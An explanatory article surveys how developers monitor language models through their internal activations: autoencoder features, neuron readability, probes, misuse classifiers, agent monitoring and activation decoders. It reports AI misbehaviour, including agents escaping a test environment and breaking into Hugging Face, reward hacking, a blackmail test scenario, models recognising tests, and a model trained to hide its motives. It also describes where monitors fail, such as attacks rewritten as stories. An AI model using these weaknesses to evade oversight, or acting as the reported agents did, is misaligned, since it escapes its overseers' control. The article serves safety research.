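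A feature may also split. A small dictionary might contain one feature for insults, while a larger one has separate features for insults about intelligence, insults in sports commentary and insults in French. A monitor that tracks only one of these will miss the others. The sparsity penalty can also stop a general feature from activating on some of the cases it appears to cover. In 2024, Chanin and colleagues found a feature for words starting with "S" that did not activate on the word "short". A more specific feature for "short" had absorbed the information about its first letter, and using one feature instead of two reduced the penalty.

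A feature's label can be more precise than the feature itself. *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, a later Astral Codex Ten guide, describes how a feature that researchers had labelled "God" could turn out to activate on any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, or on text with no logical connection to God. Different teams also obtained different dictionaries from the same model. An operator should therefore treat a dictionary as one possible description of the state, and should not draw conclusions from a feature's absence.

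Simpler tools are often better than autoencoders at detecting something specific. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team compared ordinary probes with probes that could use only autoencoder features. The ordinary probes detected harmful intent almost perfectly, even in unfamiliar kinds of prompt, where the feature-based ones did worse. *The First Mechanistic Interpretability Frontier Lab*, a podcast with two Goodfire employees, describes similar results for hallucinations, harmful intent and personal data, with features sometimes doing worse than classifiers trained on raw activations. A probe learns from labelled examples of its target and can use the whole activation vector, while an autoencoder learns to reconstruct activations in general and loses some information. But an autoencoder can reveal something that nobody thought to label, as it did in OpenAI's investigation.

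### Goodfire's case for returning to neurons

In October 2026, Goodfire researcher Nick Cammarata argued that interpretability may not need a separate dictionary. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he estimates that about 90% of neuron poles in Qwen3-32B have one main job, often with small related offshoots. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and researchers do not yet understand the remaining 2% to 4%. Cammarata helped establish the older view that neurons are hard to read, but he now thinks he and his colleagues misread their main examples. He believes one of them, the cat-and-car neuron, detects a V shape. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, it also responds to V-shaped flames and fox faces, while rounded shapes push its activation in the opposite direction.

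In superposition, one neuron can respond to unrelated concepts because they rarely occur at the same time. Cammarata proposes an alternative, which he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron first detects one pattern and comes to detect related ones during training. One neuron detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". If he is right, the examples that activate a neuron may look unrelated only because the observer has not yet found the connection.

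The 90% figure comes from what Cammarata calls preliminary audits. He says it depends on what the auditor treats as one job and on how weak an activation can be and still count. A neuron for the Titanic, for example, is also weakly active on stories of other voyages and on steam engines. Cammarata presents the essay as a working hypothesis.

Some readers compared the 90% with the results of a 2023 OpenAI project, started by Cammarata, that found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. The blogger thezvi, in a round-up of reactions to the essay, points out that the two figures are not directly comparable. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* gives a better comparison. Cammarata went back to GPT-2 XL, the model from the 2023 project, and now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons have one main meaning. The model had not changed, so the rise from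 1.7% to 70% must come from better tools and different criteria, though it is hard to tell how much each contributed.

Tigges and colleagues, including Cammarata, provided more systematic evidence in November. They switched off the weakest 92.2% of activations in the expert neurons of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that sends each token to a few of its many "expert" blocks. The model's prediction loss rose by only 2.9%. They also grouped each neuron's strong activations by the connections through which it worked. Most neurons had one group, or one that mattered far more than the rest, though some were genuinely polysemantic.

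Shone and Dunlap, who are outside Goodfire, partly support Cammarata's claim. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts to the model's output at the same time in about 1% or less of the cases they sampled. This finding is narrower than Cammarata's claim, because a neuron could still mean different things in different contexts. It may be enough for a monitor, since the surrounding text can show which meaning applies.

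Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability at Google DeepMind, objects that the essay defines a single meaning too loosely, and several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. This matters because a vague enough description can fit almost any set of examples. "Things with a V shape" is a good description only if it also predicts which new images will leave the neuron inactive. Hindustan Times reports some evidence of this kind, with the neuron active on pool tables but not on a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's reporting, quotes harsher verdicts. Chris Potts of Stanford considers the essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model.

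Even if each neuron is readable, the list of active ones may be very long. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested 23 open models and measured how many of the strongest neurons each model had to keep per token to stay within the same 2.9% rise in loss. Across the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons kept fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number kept rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. inneratom-ai also notes that Tigges and colleagues left one block, the shared expert, untouched in their test, and that counting it raises the share of active neurons kept in their model from about 8% to about 18%. These results concern sparsity, and inneratom-ai has not yet published its planned test of the 90% claim itself.

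If the claim holds, operators could monitor a model more simply by reading its neurons directly, without training an autoencoder, using GPU memory to run one, or introducing reconstruction error. *The Beauty of Something Grown*, an essay on Cammarata's work, describes the larger hope of supervising deployed models in real time with something close to a perfect brain scan. In Shone and Dunlap's tests, however, neurons selected without labelled training examples generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually less well than trained classifiers.

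Accurate labels for individual neurons might still not reveal a plan that depends on a combination of them. Nanda gives the example of a neuron for pointed objects that forms part of a plan to take over the world when it is active together with a neuron for socks. Neither label would seem worrying, though both would be correct. Cammarata accepts that we don't yet know how much such combinations matter.

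## Reducing the state to scores with probes

A probe reduces a model's internal state to one score for one property, such as whether the user is asking for help with a cyberattack. An operator can compare that score with a threshold and act on the result, which is much harder to do with a list of several hundred active features. But the developer has to decide in advance what to look for and collect labelled examples of it.

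### Fitting a linear probe

The standard probe is linear. It multiplies each number in an activation vector h by a learned weight, adds up the products and a constant b, and converts the total into a probability:

z = w·h + b

p = σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Researchers call z the logit. A logit of zero corresponds to a probability of 0.5. If w = (1.5, −0.5, 2), b = −1 and h = (0.8, 0.4, 0.6), the logit is 1.2 and the probability is 0.77.

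Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, describe the baseline method as training a logistic regression classifier on one layer's activations from a labelled dataset. The developer runs the labelled examples through the model, saves the activations and then adjusts w and b to reduce the average error. The error is −ln p for an example that has the property and −ln(1 − p) for one that does not, so a confident mistake costs more than a hesitant one. Suppose the vector above came from a harmless conversation. Its error is 1.46, and one step of gradient descent reduces it by subtracting a multiple of h from the weights:

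w′ = w − ηph, b′ = b − ηp

With a step size η of 0.5, the probability for this conversation falls from 0.77 to 0.59. Training repeats these steps over all the examples, while the monitored model's weights stay fixed.

Unreliable labels limit how accurately researchers can measure a probe's performance. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, trained probes on synthetic conversations to detect exchanges that might lead to significant harm, then tested them on real data. According to *Detecting high stakes interactions with activation probes*, a forum post about the same work, GPT-4o labelled the test data. Human checkers agreed with those labels 86.7% of the time but with one another only 77.6%, which suggests the target is vague enough that even a perfect probe would appear to make mistakes.

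Developers also have to choose which layers a probe reads. McKenzie's team used layer 31 of the 80 in Llama-3.3-70B. Google DeepMind's *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) also used a single layer from the middle of the model. Anthropic's probe, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), joins the activations of all layers into one long vector. About 1.4% of recorded attacks got past this version, and versions with fewer layers did worse. Reading every layer gives the probe more information, but the developer has to capture and store far more data to train it.

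### Combining the scores of many tokens

The formula gives a score for each token, but the operator usually needs one for the whole prompt or conversation. The simplest way to get it is to average the logits. Suppose a prompt of 10,000 tokens contains a 50-token request for malware. If the probe gives each token in the request a logit of 8 and every other token −2, the mean is

(50 × 8 + 9,950 × (−2)) / 10,000 = −1.95

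and the prompt looks harmless. Taking the maximum instead gives 8, however long the prompt is. But a long harmless prompt has more chances to produce a false alarm. If one harmless token in a million has a spuriously high score, and these errors are independent, a prompt of 1,000 tokens has a 0.1% chance of containing one. For a prompt of 900,000 tokens the chance is 59%.

An attention probe learns how much weight to give each token. It uses two learned vectors, q for the weight and v for the score:

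score = Σ exp(q·yⱼ)(v·yⱼ) / Σ exp(q·yⱼ)

Here yⱼ is the activation at token j, which Kramár and colleagues first pass through a small neural network. Such a probe can largely ignore irrelevant tokens in a short prompt, but in a long one their small weights add up. If each token in the malware request gets a weight of e⁵ (about 148) and every other token gets a weight of 1, the request has 43% of the total weight in the 10,000-token prompt, and the score is 2.3. In a 900,000-token prompt, the request's share drops below 1% and the score falls to −1.9.

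Kramár and colleagues measured this problem on Gemini 2.5 Flash. They trained most of their probes only on short prompts, then hid requests for help with cyberattacks before, after or among large collections of code. The harmless long prompts in the test averaged more than 900,000 tokens. The table also shows results for short attacks that another model had rewritten as stories, and for Gemini 2.5 Flash when they prompted it to classify the requests.

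| Classifier | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged | Short attacks missed | Rewritten attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 99.13% | 0.5% | 13.69% | 47.56% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 1.73% | 13.55% | 11.37% | 14.15% |
| Attention probe | 87.88% | 0.0% | 9.98% | 43.39% |
| Attention probe, best ten-token window | 3.03% | 1.23% | 8.58% | 42.46% |
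| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 6.06% | 0.7% | 8.58% | 20.65% |

The moving-average probe caught nearly all the long attacks, but it also flagged 75.41% of harmless multi-turn conversations about cybersecurity. Its average gives half the weight to the newest token, so a single logit of 8 after a run of −2 raises the average to 3. The researchers chose the windowed probe for their further experiments. It computes an attention-weighted average within each ten-token window and takes the highest average. This keeps distant text from diluting an attack and reduces the effect of a single odd token.

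McKenzie's team, by contrast, had found attention probes among the best. The two results are consistent, because Kramár and colleagues also found that attention probes do well when the training and test data are alike. Using long prompts to train an attention probe cut the share of long attacks it missed from 87.88% to 1.34%, but made training 22 times as expensive because the activations no longer fitted in the accelerators' memory.

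A probe that runs while the model writes has another difficulty, because the training label applies to the whole exchange. Two exchanges may begin with the same harmless chemistry lesson, and only one may go on to describe a weapon. Ordinary training would label the shared opening harmful in one case and harmless in the other, pushing its probability towards 0.5. Cunningham and colleagues therefore average the logits over 16 tokens and weight the error at each position t by how harmful the average z̄ₜ looks:

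L = Σ wₜ · error(y, σ(z̄ₜ)), where wₜ = exp(z̄ₜ) / Σ exp(z̄ₛ)

In the second formula, the sum runs over all positions s, and y is the label of the exchange. If a harmful exchange has an average logit of −4 during the lesson and 3 during the weapon description, and each lasts equally long, the lesson gets about 0.1% of the weight. The probe can therefore score the lesson as harmless with almost no penalty. In a harmless exchange, the same weighting heavily penalises any confident alarm. Removing either the averaging or the weighting let more attacks through, and removing both let the most through.

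### Setting the threshold when bad cases are rare

The threshold depends on how much weight the operator gives each kind of mistake. Kramár and colleagues chose the one that minimised a weighted error on validation data. The weights were 50 for flagging ordinary traffic, 5 for missing an attack, and 2 for flagging a harmless question about cybersecurity. When comparing classifiers, Cunningham and colleagues set each one's threshold so that it would refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations.

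False alarms matter so much because attacks are rare. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that one session in 10,000 is bad and a monitor catches 90% of bad sessions, but it flags 1% of normal ones instead of 2%. The table shows the results for a million sessions if every flagged session gets a second check with the same error rates.

| | Bad sessions flagged | Normal sessions flagged | Share of flags that are right |
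|---|---|---|---|
| First check | 90 of 100 | 9,999 of 999,900 | 0.9% |
| Both checks | 81 of 100 | about 100 of 999,900 | 45% |

The first check alone is not enough to justify refusing service or calling in a human. But it reduces a million sessions to about 10,000, few enough for a second check that is slower and uses more compute. A probe suits the first stage because it reuses activations that the model has already computed. McKenzie and colleagues report that probes use six orders of magnitude less compute than monitoring with a medium-sized language model. An operator will usually set the first threshold low, accepting more false alarms, because sessions cleared by the first check never reach the second.

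The 45% assumes that the two checks make independent mistakes. If the second check repeated half of the first one's false alarms, about 5,000 normal sessions would still be flagged and only 1.6% of flags would be correct. Two classifiers that read the same words may well wrongly flag the same harmless conversations. Cunningham and colleagues trained a probe and separate language-model classifiers on the same kind of data. On recorded attack attempts, the probe's scores correlated less with a classifier's scores than two classifiers' scores did with each other. This supports pairing a probe with a language model, although weaker correlation doesn't make their mistakes independent.

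### Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's misuse monitors

Anthropic's monitor is meant to detect jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards, in requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An earlier version used one language model to classify the user's prompt and another to classify the reply. Attackers got around it by scattering a question through computer code, or by having the model answer in riddles that made sense only beside the prompt. Anthropic then switched to a classifier that reads the prompt and reply together, which made these attacks harder but used 50% more compute.

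Probes brought the cost down. In the current design, a linear probe on all layers scores every exchange while Claude Sonnet 4.5 writes. If the score crosses a threshold, a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, reads the exchange, and the system combines the two logits:

z = 0.55 × z(probe) + 0.45 × z(classifier)

Cunningham and colleagues tried this on real traffic throughout December 2025. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the combined system flagged 0.05% for refusal. By Anthropic's accounting, the system uses about a fortieth of the compute needed to run the single exchange classifier on everything. A previous two-stage design used a small language model for the first stage, which accounted for about 77% of the total compute. Replacing that model with the probe eliminated nearly all of that compute. To illustrate the difference, the researchers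 calculated that an all-layer probe on an open model, Gemma 3 27B, would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, against about 8 billion for a separate model with 4 billion parameters.

A refusal rate of 0.05% is low, but it doesn't measure how many refusals were correct. If one exchange in 100,000 were a real attack, the system would refuse about 50 exchanges for each attack, so at most 2% of refusals would be correct. The two-stage design without a probe had a slightly lower rate, 0.036%.

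Anthropic paid outsiders to attack the system. In about 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts, they found one serious vulnerability and no jailbreak that worked on all eight target questions. The two-stage design without a probe had five serious vulnerabilities in 569,000 attempts. The new rate is lower, but one event is too few to establish an improvement. If the underlying rate had stayed the same, 198,000 attempts would have produced one vulnerability or none about 48% of the time. The test is good evidence that the probe saved money without a large loss of protection, and weaker evidence that it added protection.

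DeepMind's probes work only on prompts, so an operator can act before the model writes anything, but such probes cannot detect harm that becomes clear only in the reply. The windowed probe in the table above flagged 0.7% of ordinary short prompts. If one prompt in 10,000 were an attack, only about 1.3% of the prompts it flagged would be attacks, so it too needs a second stage.

Kramár and colleagues gave their probe two thresholds. The system passes prompts that score below the lower one, flags those above the upper one, and sends the rest to Gemini. Anthropic's design instead sends every exchange the probe finds suspicious to the classifier, including those with the highest scores. Sending 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower weighted error than using the probe or Gemini alone. The researchers estimate that such a combination can beat Gemini 2.5 Flash alone at roughly a fiftieth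 of its cost. But the error bars are wide and mostly overlap, so the saving is better established than the gain in accuracy.

Google drew on these findings for the probes it has since put into its public Gemini services. The error rates above come from test sets, which differ from live traffic in the mix of prompts and in how hard attackers try. Kramár and colleagues say that their methods do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the monitor. The probe missed 42.46% of rewritten attacks, which suggests that such attackers could often evade it.

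### Monitoring agents

*How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes the four-layer system OpenAI uses to monitor its own models for misconduct, which starts with activation probes. OpenAI has tuned the probes to catch as much as possible, even if that means false alarms, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised Actions*. Flagged activity goes to a language model that examines the agent's conversation, reasoning and tool use. If that model also finds something suspicious, an investigating agent reconstructs the events. For sensitive work, a further layer compares the transcript with network logs before the case goes to a human.

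OpenAI also sends the second layer a random 5% of the activity that the probes pass. Diario TI's *OpenAI*, a Spanish-language news article, reports that the company is still assessing whether the probes detect unfamiliar kinds of misconduct. The sample is more useful for measuring misses than for preventing them. At the rates in the worked example, ten bad sessions in a million would get past the probes, and a 5% sample would include one for every two million sessions. Each would represent about twenty that the sample left out, and might show the developers a kind of misconduct missing from their training data.

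Two of OpenAI's most sensitive sources of data, the reinforcement-learning runs of its leading models and internal traffic from its coding agent Codex, skip the probes and go straight to the second layer. NDTV Profit attributes this to the probes' sensitivity. Because of this bypass, the company's success stories are limited evidence about probes. In September 2026, for example, the system detected within 15 minutes that a model in a training run had reached the internet from a supposedly isolated environment, but runs of this type currently skip the probes.

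OpenAI also replayed an incident from July, in which its agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In the replay, the system raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the first escape and more than 30 hours before the break-in. Diario TI notes that OpenAI ran the replay itself and that nobody has published an independent check. The alarm also came from the whole system, so it doesn't show how much the probes contributed. Neither news report gives the probes' error rates.

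The base rate is different for reward hacking, which means getting a high score on a task without doing what the task was meant to require, for example by copying an answer key. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports finding it in 50% to 96% of runs, across three open models (Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max) and three benchmarks for agents. If half of all runs involve reward hacking, about 99% of the flags from a monitor with 90% detection and 1% false positives are correct, so the operator has less need for a second stage to filter out false alarms. However, the base rate depends on how reward hacking is defined. Goodfire's examples include copying a solution from memory, which breaks the instructions, but also recognising an evaluation and reasoning about hidden tests, which a model could do without cheating.

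Goodfire found its signal, a direction in activation space, by applying the method behind the refusal score to simple synthetic examples of code. To check what the direction represented, Goodfire looked for internet text that activated it strongly. One passage was about computer makers who design processors to do well on speed tests rather than in use, and another was about a mapping program that hid information it would need later. The direction therefore has some connection with gaming a measure in general, beyond the code it came from.

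Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools, says its probes catch cases that a language model reading the written reasoning misses, and that they generalise well beyond their training data. It also says they are efficient enough to monitor training runs in real time, whereas having a second language model judge every output is slow and prohibitively expensive. The saving is plausible given the DeepMind and Anthropic figures, but those come from other models and tasks.

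Goodfire suggests using the alarms to pause a run or to fix the tasks that encourage cheating. Using the score as a penalty would be riskier, because training a model against a probe can make the probe less informative.

### Finding out what a probe has learned

The passages that activated Goodfire's direction describe someone else cheating. A probe for cheating, like the concealment features in Claude Mythos Preview, may therefore respond to the topic as well as the act. Any probe can have this problem if its positive and negative examples differ in subject matter. If every attack in the training data contains the word "malware" and no harmless example does, a probe can get a perfect score on that data by detecting the word.

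The remedy is to include harmless examples on the same topic. Kramár and colleagues had cybersecurity experts collect questions that resemble attacks, such as a request to explain how hackers carried out the 2017 breach of the credit agency Equifax. Their chosen probe still flagged 6.71% of these short questions, about ten times its rate on ordinary prompts. Cunningham and colleagues likewise found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the language-model classifiers did. Both probes evidently learned more than the topic, since they left most harmless questions about it unflagged. But the topic still seems to raise the score, so the false alarms fall mainly on security specialists and scientists.

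Testing on a different dataset can reveal other shortcuts. *Cross dataset transfer evaluation of deception probes*, a forum post, trained probes on three Llama models. On dialogues from their own dataset, the probes' AUROC rose from 0.863 for the smallest model to 0.936 for the largest, but they transferred poorly to other datasets. The probes may have picked up the style of one set of dialogues, or the datasets may label different things as deception. Small tests can also be unstable. In an earlier trial from the same post, with only about 17 honest dialogues in the validation set, AUROC ranged from 0.88 to 0.97 depending on the random seed.

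Probes can transfer well to new kinds of data. McKenzie and colleagues report that their probes, trained on synthetic text, generalised robustly to varied real data, including medical transcripts and records of tool use. Developers still have to test whether a particular probe transfers, preferably on data from the setting where it will be used.

Even a probe that works on new data may not justify the trouble of capturing activations. Mishra, Sharma and Kumar (2026) compared a probe with eight predictors that use no hidden states in *Confidence Without Cause*. They wrote physics problems that include an irrelevant detail, such as the floor area of the laboratory in a question about kinetic energy. Each problem came in four versions that differed only in this detail, and a computer algebra system verified that the detail could not affect the answer. They counted a model as sensitive to a problem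 if changing the detail cut the probability the model assigned to the correct answer by a factor of at least 1.65. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was sensitive to half of the 140 problems.

The researchers trained the probe to predict this sensitivity from the activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model wrote anything. They tested it on problems that were not in its training data.

| Predictor | AUROC |
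|---|---|
| Linear probe on layer 18 | 0.760 |
| Classifier on the uncertainty of the next token | 0.727 |
| Comparison of the outputs for two versions | 0.668 |
| Classifier on the words of the prompt | 0.651 |
| Classifier on the written reasoning | 0.599 |
| Language model as judge | 0.480 |

The probe looks clearly useful when compared with the words of the prompt, but its lead over next-token uncertainty is only 0.033 (95% interval −0.074 to 0.141), so the test did not establish a difference between the two. The uncertainty classifier uses the next-token probabilities that a model already produces, which are far easier to obtain than hidden states. With the threshold set to flag 10% of the insensitive problems, the uncertainty classifier did slightly better, missing 64.3% of the sensitive ones compared with the probe's 71.4%, though both would make poor alarms at that setting.

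The probe's AUROC of 0.760 is slightly inflated because Mishra and colleagues tried all 28 layers and reported the best one. A correctness probe, trained only to predict whether the model would answer correctly, reached 0.766, so the sensitivity probe may merely be detecting hard problems. To check, the researchers removed the part of the sensitivity probe's score that the correctness probe could explain, and its AUROC fell only to 0.738. Difficulty therefore accounts for some of the signal, but apparently not most of it.

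The researchers also built 15 new problems after training a probe on layer 16. Its AUROC on them was 0.820, but this may overstate how well the probe transfers, because the set mixed two types of problem. In ten, the detail was the same quantity in different units, such as 200 W and 0.2 kW, and in five it was an irrelevant quantity with the same unit as the answer. The probe gave the first type high scores and the second type low ones. Within each type, its AUROC was only 0.688 and 0.667, though the samples were too small to be conclusive. When one type contains more positive cases than another, a probe can raise its overall AUROC by recognising the type, even if it ranks the cases within each type no better than chance.

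The main test has a similar problem, because 71% of the held-out problems shared a template cluster with problems in the training set. When the researchers instead held out a whole branch of physics, the AUROC was 0.750, but this was not statistically significant because probes trained on shuffled labels often did as well (p = 0.368). Many of the probe's most confident errors were on harmless problems built on the same template as a sensitive one. The probe had learned to recognise the kind of problem that tends to disturb Qwen, but not what disturbed it most, which was a distracting number very close to the correct answer.

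## Translating internal state into words

A probe scores one property, which its developer must choose before training. An investigator who does not yet know what to look for can instead use an activation decoder, a language model that receives another model's activations and describes them in words or answers questions about them. The decoder usually starts as a copy of the model under study, called the target. Anyone can read its output, but a fluent description may include information that the activations did not contain.

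### From inserted activations to trained decoders

The first decoders needed no training. Patchscopes (Ghandeharioun et al., 2024) and SelfIE (Chen et al., 2024) took an activation from one run of a model and inserted it into another run, in place of a placeholder's activation. For example, an investigator could capture an activation from a passage about Paris, insert it into a request to describe "?", and see whether the model wrote about Paris.

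An ordinary model never receives middle-layer activations in that position during training. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) found that an unmodified copy of the target model produced nonsense. Pan and colleagues had already trained a decoder for this task, which they called LatentQA. They gave the target a system prompt (instructions placed before the conversation), captured its activations, and trained the decoder on them to answer questions whose answers followed from the instructions.

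### Activation Oracles

An Activation Oracle is a decoder trained to answer any question about a set of activations. Its prompt has the number of the layer they came from, one placeholder for each activation, and the question, such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" As Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) explain in *Activation Oracles*, the program adds each captured vector v to the oracle's own vector h at the matching placeholder, near the start of the network:

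h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

The double bars stand for a vector's length. If h = (3, 4), its length is 5, so a captured vector of (0, 20) shrinks to (0, 5) and h′ is (3, 9). This rescaling lets the same oracle take activations from any layer, or the difference between two activations.

The researchers trained each oracle on about a million examples of three kinds. Some were Pan and colleagues' questions about system prompts, such as a question about the tone of an assistant told to act like a pirate. Others were yes-or-no questions from seven existing classification datasets. In the third kind, the oracle received between 1 and 20 activations from ordinary text and had to predict up to 20 tokens just before or after them. This task needs no human labels, so the supply of examples is practically unlimited. Training took 10 GPU-hours for a model with 8 billion parameters and 90 for one with 70 billion.

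The oracle was trained only on activations from the original target model, but it was tested on fine-tuned versions. In one test, each of 20 versions of Gemma 2 9B gave hints about a secret word but never stated it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. In another test, a version of Llama 3.3 70B followed hidden instructions written in code. The oracle recovered them 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the best earlier method. Simple prompting did better than the oracle on this task because, according to Anthropic's summary of the work, prompting could get the model to reveal its secret.

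A score of 21% is a large improvement, but the oracle still gave the wrong word about four times out of five. Karvonen and colleagues did not train it to express uncertainty, so it usually answers even when it has little information. An auditor could use the word as a lead, but would need to check it before reporting it as a finding.

The oracle also helped identify what fine-tuning had changed. The researchers ran the original and the fine-tuned model on the same harmless prompt, subtracted one set of activations from the other and asked the oracle to describe the difference. A second model used its answer to guess what the fine-tuning had taught. The oracle scored 2 out of 5, which meant the guess had the right subject, such as risky financial advice. The existing method scored the same but needed about 100 trial runs to tune it for each task.

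### Reading a state or reconstructing the text

Suppose an oracle correctly answers that the user is a doctor. Because the activations contain much of the conversation, the oracle may have reconstructed the text and inferred the answer from it. Researchers call this text inversion. The investigator learns nothing beyond what was in the transcript, and the oracle can look better than it is.

One way to test an oracle is to ask it for information that is not in the text. Karvonen and colleagues fine-tuned models on the tastes of 100 invented people, then gave each model only a sentence such as "My name is Maria Silva". The oracle had to name the person's favourite food, sport or board game from the model's activations. Its accuracy was about 14% for the open models, compared with about 5% for an untrained copy. The oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%.

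The oracles therefore read something that only the target's training could have supplied. They also missed most of what that training supplied, since the fine-tuned models themselves answered over 80% of open questions about these people. Some of that information may not have been available to read. In a related dataset, linear probes reached only 25%, and the fine-tuned models did little better than chance on yes-or-no versions of the questions.

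Even without text inversion, an oracle may infer something that the target did not. In Anthropic's example, the target represents several facts about a user but has not inferred that the user is Irish. An oracle that has learned to predict nationality could infer it from those facts. A linear probe can do less of this because it only computes a weighted sum.

*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) identifies problems with the system-prompt dataset and the task of predicting neighbouring text. It proposes better conversations, text that the target wrote, activations from several layers and positions, and a stronger inserted signal. According to the paper, these changes are a partial remedy, and the largest gains are likely to come from a better training task that needs no labels.

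### How a natural language autoencoder works

A question put to an oracle can suggest an answer. If an investigator asks whether the model thinks the user is Russian, "yes" is a plausible guess whatever the activations contain. A natural language autoencoder (NLA), a method Anthropic published in May 2026, receives no question.

An NLA consists of two language models that start as copies of the target. The first, the verbalizer, receives a fixed prompt with one activation h in place of a token, and writes a description z of four or five short passages. The second, the reconstructor, sees only z and tries to rebuild the activation. It has only the target's layers up to the one that h came from, followed by a learned linear map that turns its last state into an estimate ĥ. The error is

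‖h − ĥ‖²

with all activations first scaled to a length of 1.

The reconstructor is straightforward to train because it can learn directly from the difference between ĥ and h. The verbalizer is harder to train because it outputs a sequence of chosen words, and the error doesn't directly show how to change them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore use reinforcement learning. For their open models, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of the same activation, and the reward for each is the negative of its reconstruction error. If three descriptions have errors of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.7, training makes the first two more likely, because their errors are below the average of 0.4, and the third less likely. A penalty also discourages the verbalizer from drifting away from normal language.

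The verbalizer and reconstructor both need initial training before this stage. Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and wrote what a language model might be "thinking" at the end of each. The verbalizer learned to produce these summaries from activations, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activations from the summaries.

The usual measure of success is the fraction of variance explained:

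FVE = 1 − (average reconstruction error) / (average squared distance of activations from their mean)

If activations lie an average squared distance of 0.5 from their mean and the reconstructions have an average squared error of 0.15, the fraction of variance explained (FVE) is 0.7. Always guessing the mean would score 0, and a perfect reconstruction would score 1. The practice stage alone reached 0.3 to 0.4, and reinforcement learning raised this to between 0.6 and 0.8, so even the best of these NLAs left about a fifth of the variance unexplained.

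### Auditing Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used NLAs to investigate Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. Early versions sometimes answered an English prompt in Russian or another language. In one such conversation, the NLA's descriptions mentioned Russian well before the reply began, and even before the user mentioned vodka. Across five conversations, each with a different language, the descriptions repeatedly mentioned the language the model would later use and rarely mentioned other foreign languages. The researchers suspected faulty training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the reply in its original language. They searched the training data and found matching examples, which are strong evidence because they don't depend on reading activations.

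It was harder to tell whether the model suspected that it was being tested. If it did, its good behaviour in a test might not carry over to real use. In one scenario, Claude learns that an engineer who plans to shut it down is having an affair, which it could use to blackmail him. Claude declined to do so and, in one transcript, never mentioned a test, but the NLA's description included "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me."

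To measure this more widely, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from each transcript's replies and had a language model grade the NLA's description of each. They flagged a transcript if even one description referred to testing. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the grader on 97%. The rates below come from the paper and from Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers.

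| Transcripts | Share flagged |
|---|---|
| Test of destructive actions while coding | 16% |
| SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark | 26% |
| Internal Claude Code sessions | 4% (2 of 50) |
| Ordinary Claude.ai conversations | under 1% |

In the destructive-action test, Claude never stated any suspicion. The two flagged Claude Code sessions were conversations about designing evaluations. The rate exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those the model never mentioned being tested.

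Nobody can directly observe what the model believes, so the researchers changed conditions that ought to affect it. They rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to look more realistic, for example by turning an exam question into a request from someone in a laboratory. The rate fell or stayed the same in every case, though several differences were within the noise. They also computed a direction associated with being tested, using a prompt that told the model it was being tested. Adding this direction to the activations raised the rate on all six evaluations they tried, and subtracting it lowered the rate.

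These results fit the researchers' interpretation, but each has another possible explanation. Rewriting an exam question changes how the text looks as well as what the model might believe, so a verbalizer that only recognised exam questions could produce the same result. Steering adds the direction to every layer, including the one the verbalizer reads, so the result may only show that the verbalizer can read that direction. Subtracting the direction also reduced the suspicion the model stated in its own replies, which is stronger evidence for the researchers' interpretation. Overall, there is strong evidence that Opus 4.6 represents something about testing without mentioning it, but weaker evidence that this amounts to a belief that affects what the model does.

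The percentages also depend on how many descriptions are sampled from each transcript. If 0.5% of a transcript's descriptions refer to testing, a sample of 50 has a 22% chance of including one, and a sample of 10 has a 5% chance. The count can also miss obvious cases. On the blackmail test, the NLA's descriptions showed awareness of testing less often than the model's own text did, and descriptions of tokens right next to an open statement of suspicion could fail to mention it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the rates only to compare evaluations or conditions.

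### The auditing game

The researchers also tested whether NLAs could help an auditor discover a hidden motive. They used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that Marks and colleagues had trained on documents about an invented Oxford study. The documents listed 52 supposed biases of reward models, the programs that score a model's replies during training. One was a preference for recipes with chocolate. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these biases and conceal why.

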